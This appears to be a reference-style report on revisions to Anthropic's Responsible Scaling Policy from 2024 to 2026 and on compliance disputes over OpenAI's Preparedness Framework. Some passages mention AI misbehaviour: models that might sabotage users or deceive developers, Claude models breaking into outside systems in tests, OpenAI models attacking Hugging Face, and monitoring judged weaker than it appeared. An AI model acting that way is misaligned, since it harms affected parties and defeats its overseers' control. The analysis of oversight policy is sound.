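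In the changelog to version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain" the promise because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons program, and gave models that could dramatically speed up AI progress a separate threshold.

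On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards. That day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in the Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released the model without publicly defining ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define future levels in advance. The spokesperson also pointed to the past versions and descriptions of major changes on the company's website. Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time", saying that Anthropic followed a defined process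 rigorously, and cited the roles of the board and the Trust. Lovely replied in the article that the Trust appeared to be behind schedule in appointing directors.

After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this response but pointed out that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked. He also clarified that the website's version history did not flag the change, but a "redline", a PDF marked up to show revisions, discussed it. The changelogs in the ordinary copies of versions 2.1 and 2.2 contain the same explanation.

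Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had published ASL-4 capability thresholds seven weeks before it released Opus 4, but it had not included the tests it originally promised or described the ASL-4 safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left the safeguards for "a future update", and Williams and Freund found that the company never clearly defined them. It is unclear whether the 2023 promise covered safeguards. According to a footnote in version 1.0, an ASL primarily meant a set of safety measures, which suggests that it did. But in the table summarizing the levels, Anthropic promised only capabilities and warning signs.

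Anthropic weakened the promise by replacing it through its own amendment process seven months before releasing Opus 4. Showing that Anthropic broke the promise would require evidence that it trained a model past the ASL-3 warning line while version 1.0 still applied, and none has emerged. Obsolete reported that even in May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 definitely needed ASL-3 safeguards, and was applying them as a precaution because it could not rule out the risk.

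### From numbers to descriptions

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, criticized the October 2024 version for replacing numerical thresholds with looser descriptions. The clearest example is the test of whether a model could operate on its own. In version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed at least half of the tasks in the test, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as a pass. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including writing a program that spreads itself across poorly protected computers. Passing three of them would have been enough to require ASL-3 safeguards.

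Version 2.0 made the ability to do a wide range of such tasks a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing, and Anthropic would only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by then. The company also dropped the sixfold safety buffer and its requirement for a fixed set of tests. Instead, staff would make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the "ultimate determination".

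Anthropic argued that tests written in advance could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons to replace particular tests, since a task from 2023 can quickly become a poor measure of a newer model. But outsiders can judge a result of three passes out of five much more easily than whether two executives weighed a written argument fairly.

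SaferAI's criticism does not fit every part of version 2.0. Anthropic kept the rule about testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also added a threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which version 1.0 had mentioned only in its early guesses about ASL-4. Part of the threshold is two years of growth in effective compute within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the most capable models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so this would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, which would be hard to measure precisely.

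The new checkpoint still weakened the policy, because a model's test score no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic acknowledged this in the changelog and said it no longer believed that abilities at that level needed ASL-3 protection.

### The failures Anthropic reported

When it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four cases in which it had not fully met the requirements:

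- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which version 1.0 arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

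Anthropic broke its promises in all four cases, except perhaps the change of tasks, where it considered the wording ambiguous. The company said all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay, but the weak testing methods and the missing buffer were more serious, because the first policy depended on finding a model's real abilities while it was still a safe distance from being dangerous. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet predict that distance with confidence.

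Anthropic deserves credit for reporting failures that outsiders would probably never have found. It responded to the weak testing methods by starting to track such gaps systematically, but in the other cases it changed the rules. It doubled the testing interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and it removed the buffer requirement. Both changes weakened the policy, although the buffer had offered less protection than it seemed to because Anthropic could not measure it.

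### The escape clause

Every version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of what other developers were doing. The company greatly widened this exception in October 2024.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose AI work is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses "a serious risk for the world" |
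| Why Anthropic could loosen its rules | AI could help defend against the threat | Anthropic would add only a small amount of risk |
| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments and explain its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |

Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in version 1.0. In a footnote, it wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too, and warned of a "race to the bottom". Anthropic kept part of that principle in version 2.0, where it measured help with CBRN weapons against the online resources available in 2023. A rival's newer chatbot therefore could not make Claude count as less dangerous, but it could now give Anthropic a reason to apply weaker safeguards to Claude.

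The case for the wider clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model that has none. By keeping its safeguards, Anthropic might lose customers to a less careful company without making anyone much safer. But every developer can use the same argument. If five companies sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, each can say that removing its own safeguards adds little risk because the other four models exist. If all five remove them, no model has safeguards. Anthropic's original policy was meant to help prevent this by setting an example for other companies.

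The wider clause was probably the most important weakening of the policy in this period, because it could apply to any required safeguard. Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The company is not known to have used the clause before dropping its pause commitment in 2026.

### Insiders and model theft

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect model weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees, among others. In version 2.0 of its scaling policy, the company promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, it promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

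Anthropic counted insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of their skill, if they had continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. It did not publish how many of its employees had such access.

Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 danger from CBRN weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a "universal jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. For models that can automate junior AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

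The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about which danger is more likely. But in version 1.0 Anthropic considered theft serious enough to require ASL-3 security before training. It warned that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in safeguards for less than 1 percent of the cost of training it. Nothing in the 2025 changelog suggests that removing them had become harder.

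The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025), the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He thought the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff, and noted that outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still required protection against organized cybercrime, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could provide that if employee accounts were a weak point.

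Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard when the company decided to treat Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. If so, Anthropic would have broken its promise unless it had equally strong temporary measures, which the policy allowed. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have had such measures and found them too burdensome to keep, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic broke its promise. The change did weaken the standard, and its timing makes it look as if Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it already had.

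### Which changes were quiet

A revision is quiet if it reduces one of a company's duties and the company's own summaries of its changes don't disclose the reduction. Anthropic publicly announced version 2.0, and *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the document as "significantly updated". Anthropic disclosed some of the individual changes more clearly than others.

| Change | In the website's version history? | In the policy's changelog? | Class |
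|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-4 promise replaced (October 2024) | No | Not until March 2025 | Weakening |
| Autonomy threshold made a checkpoint (October 2024) | No | Yes | Weakening |
| Testing interval doubled (October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Weakening |
| Sixfold buffer dropped (October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Weakening |
| Escape clause widened (October 2024) | No | No | Weakening |
| AI research threshold split in two (March 2025) | Yes | Yes | Clarification |
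| More insiders excluded (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Weakening |

Anthropic listed the May 2025 change, explained it and published a redline, so "quiet" is a poor description of it. Greenblatt himself said he appreciated the page that tracked these updates. Anthropic did play the change down by calling it "a minor revision". "Quiet" better describes the removal of the ASL-4 promise. Anthropic's changelog openly discussed that removal by the time Lovely wrote, but for more than five months before that, readers could discover it only by comparing the two policies. Even in March 2025, the version history mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced.

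In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to record "any differences" from the previous version in a changelog, but the changelog covered only "the most notable changes" and left out the wider escape clause, which added a new reason for lowering safeguards. That omission is much harder to excuse than leaving out minor edits, and on a plain reading it broke the promise. Anthropic's website now has a redline for the footnote changed in version 2.2, but none for version 2.0, which rewrote most of the policy.

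## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, its promise to stop training or releasing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was the largest weakening of the policy so far. Anthropic gave its reasons in a public announcement, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a detailed blog post.

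### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. Williams and Freund, who analyzed the rewrite for the research organization GovAI, think it is unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

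Anthropic's new policy also outlines safeguards for only one level beyond its current models, while the old policy covered two. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to protect its most capable future models against theft by governments, which is roughly Level 4 on a security scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic now recommends that standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Karnofsky emphasized how much work the existing ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that RAND's Level 5 is not currently possible.

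The company also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. The old policy required Anthropic to argue in writing, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and had promised similar reports for stronger models.

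Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks, without explaining why in the new text. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer expect AI to cause a catastrophe through these weapons.

### What it kept and added

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. These include filters that block dangerous answers and controls against model theft. The rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard.

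The main addition was the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto it did not have over the old escape clause.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". On 2 April it reported that it had met two of them by launching "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. Neither goal was very demanding, since launching a project does not in itself improve security. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

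The promises closest to the old pause commitment depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which under the current policy are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
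| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. If four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth does not, neither of the first two promises requires Anthropic to delay. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

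### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the overall danger from AI depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone might achieve little. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could even make things worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

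The last step is the hardest to establish. Suppose a year of Anthropic's development carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a year of its competitors' development carries 5 percent. If Anthropic paused for the year and its competitors' risk stayed the same, the total would fall from about 6 percent to 5. The pause would backfire only if their risk rose above about 6 percent. This could happen, for instance, if they relied on Anthropic's safety research or if careless companies took over its customers and influence. But Anthropic does not estimate the size of this effect in its policy.

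The length of the pause also matters. A company would probably fall far behind if it stopped for two years, but might not if it stopped for two months. The argument therefore supports limiting how long Anthropic must pause more than it supports removing the promise altogether. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to stop for up to three months while it told governments and competitors what it had found. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

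A second, more persuasive argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Such an admission could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, but avoiding it could mislead everyone else about the risk. Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest.

If the problem is collective, though, the natural solution is regulation that binds every company. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic should then be lobbying harder for it. In late November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, Amodei outlined legislation that was closer to what the company's argument required. It would include mandatory testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

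### Whether the promise had been binding

Karnofsky described the old policy as containing "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Critics argue that "implied" is too weak a word, and the earlier texts support them. In the first version, for example, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

On the other hand, Anthropic's board had always been able to amend the policy, and the escape clause permitted the company to lower its safeguards because of competitors. Anyone who read the footnotes could have learned this. But Williams and Freund believe that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

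The misunderstanding may have helped the company recruit. Amodei says its responsible practices attracted many of its recruits. He does not say how many had the pause commitment in mind, but anyone who did joined partly because of a promise the company later withdrew.

Williams and Freund started out "rather negative" about version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, because the second would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. They also valued the new information about models that Anthropic uses only internally, which no other leading company was publishing in such a structured way.

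They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Those who preferred honesty to an empty promise had a reasonable view, but they assumed the promise was empty because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Someone who thought the company might have kept its word would see a much larger loss.

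### The revisions from April to July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in just over three months.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | New definition of the AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause when no rule requires it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Strengthening |
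| 3.3 (26 May) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Stricter in one way, looser in another |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Higher AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mostly weakening |

The research threshold matters most because it is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The wording did not make clear whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is a higher bar because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

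In the company's example, a typical year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would bring two years of improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

Since version 3.1, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the current rate only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate the company achieved before AI contributed significantly. The trend must now be "likely" to lead to further acceleration,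 while previously the policy required only that it "could" do so.

Suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 10 points a year on some scale. Research then gets harder, and progress would slow to 5 points a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. Under version 3.1, this could count as crossing the threshold, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would need to reach 20 points a year.

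Anthropic argued that AI which offsets a slowdown may keep progress steady without accelerating it. That is a fair reason if the only concern is runaway acceleration. But in this example AI already accounts for half of the company's progress, and people may struggle to supervise that work whether or not the overall pace is rising.

The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect. But no public evidence shows that those models would have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic disclosed the change both in the policy and in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

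The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, which makes the threshold stricter. But the model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon without one. A model that saved such an expert six months of work might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Crossing the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to extending its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use.

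Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted Risk Reports. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get them. Now Anthropic must give them to at least 200 people, which would be less than 4 percent of its current staff, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited its growing size and the sensitivity of some information, which are both real concerns. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now see everything it leaves out.

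### What outside reviewers found

METR tested the new system by reviewing two parts of the August Risk Report. Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and the company had concluded that its models were below that capability threshold. The Trust can also request a review.

In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods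 would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

This reassurance is limited because it will not hold as the models improve. A model too weak to do serious damage is safe even if its training has failed, but a stronger one would need working safeguards. The review was also limited, since METR saw only the internal version of the report and described its own work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

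The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

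Anthropic's published report was more confident than the private version. It said that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

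The public statement was technically accurate, but it hid how close Anthropic was to the point where its duties would change. Readers learned this because Anthropic voluntarily showed METR the private version and let METR publish its view. That is more than outsiders could have learned under the old policy. But the new policy gives no one outside Anthropic the power to stop training or release. No rule makes either depend on a reviewer's conclusions, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

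### The threshold met in November

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn, it kept revising what it told investors about the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

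Anthropic said it based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect its research to accelerate before it has proof from any single model. Acting on forecasts is also sensible when benchmark scores show a change only months later. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the finding on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

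METR had published an assessment five days before the finding, with most of the key evidence redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models, so the doubling is far from certain.

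At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for a state it calls "eyes on everything". The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or by the AI systems themselves. It also plans more ambitious security research and outside review of its reports on this work. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding. Among other things, it has to decide whether the finding makes any existing model "highly capable", since the promises to delay apply to such models and the finding is about the company's pace.

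The old promise would probably have mattered most at this point. The 2025 policy required stricter security at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide the required safeguards. It would have had to meet the standard, stop, or publicly use its escape clause. It might also have been slower to announce that it had crossed the threshold. The finding is therefore some evidence for Anthropic's argument that a company will be more candid when candor has fewer consequences. It also shows that the admission now requires Anthropic to halt little of its work.

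Critics of the race consider the acceleration itself the main problem. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. He had earlier concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to competitors if it failed. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs the same development its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

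### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the finding, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, to begin pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests earlier in the year.

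News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Rojas described a delay in training a future model and said that models already on sale were unaffected. A training delay will probably postpone a later release, but it does not hold back a finished model.

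Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. As a trial, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial.

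The decision followed weeks of pressure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon spoke at the protest. A coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, although rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend.

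The delay weakens one criticism of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise. The company had said in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its rules did not cover, and it then did so, although this somewhat set back its most important work. It could also time the delay to suit the actual risk, whereas fixed rules from 2023 might have forced a pause too early or too late.

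But the delay also undermines Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise. In February, the company warned that pausing while others moved forward could make the world less safe. In November it paused anyway, before any competitor had agreed to do the same. Amodei still rejects a full halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". A six-week delay is consistent with that view, but it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses.

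The critics' strongest remaining point is that nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to this delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. Under the old commitment, outsiders could at least have compared the safeguards with a published standard and accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it went ahead without them. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company can start training in January without changing its rules.

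## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and disputes over compliance

OpenAI's frontier safety framework still says that if a model reaches the top risk level, the company must halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. Critics have twice accused OpenAI of ignoring the framework, first over a coding model it released that February and again after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, OpenAI gave a model the top rating for the first time. It released the model two days later, after delaying it for several weeks.

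### How the framework works

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Both disputes concern the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could cause harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no real precedent.

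| Risk area | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person | Security controls; protection against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Security controls; protection against misuse; protection against misalignment |
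| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineering assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

Protection against misuse is meant to stop people from doing harm with a model, while protection against misalignment guards against the model itself deceiving its developers or working around their controls.

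OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's nearest equivalent requires only a doubling of the pace.

In each of the three areas, reaching Critical means OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has a long appendix on safeguards for High models but no Critical standard, so OpenAI would have to write one and could resume development soon afterward. The company said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

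The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it first.

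### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI removed persuasion from the 2025 version of the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on its investigations of influence operations.

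The explanation is partly reasonable, since a propaganda campaign rarely kills thousands of people at once. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks using criteria it introduced in the same revision. A model's persuasive ability can no longer delay its release under the framework.

The company also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It put long-range autonomy on the same list, meaning the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. This change seemed minor at the time but became central to the dispute in 2026.

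A new clause lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", a requirement that Anthropic's similar escape clause did not include.

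However, the last condition may require very little. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with only slightly stronger ones. The condition about overall risk is the main restraint, and OpenAI decides whether it has met it. There is no public sign that the company has used the clause. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' releases whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that.

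### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, saying that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the warning threshold on all three of its main hacking tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent for the previous Codex model.

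OpenAI added several protections against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. However, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, said OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

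The disputed words are in the framework's table of risks. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by its own staff. The entry has no exception for models with limited autonomy.

OpenAI relied on the next column, which describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

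Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a company, and another table in the framework links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy. But the disputed entry refers to an appendix that already provides for this argument. The appendix lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act on its own.

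On the plain reading, OpenAI can meet the requirement by demonstrating that the model has low autonomy, whereas OpenAI reads the requirement as not applying to such a model at all. The difference matters most when autonomy is hard to measure, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for it. OpenAI had rated the model High on hacking because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

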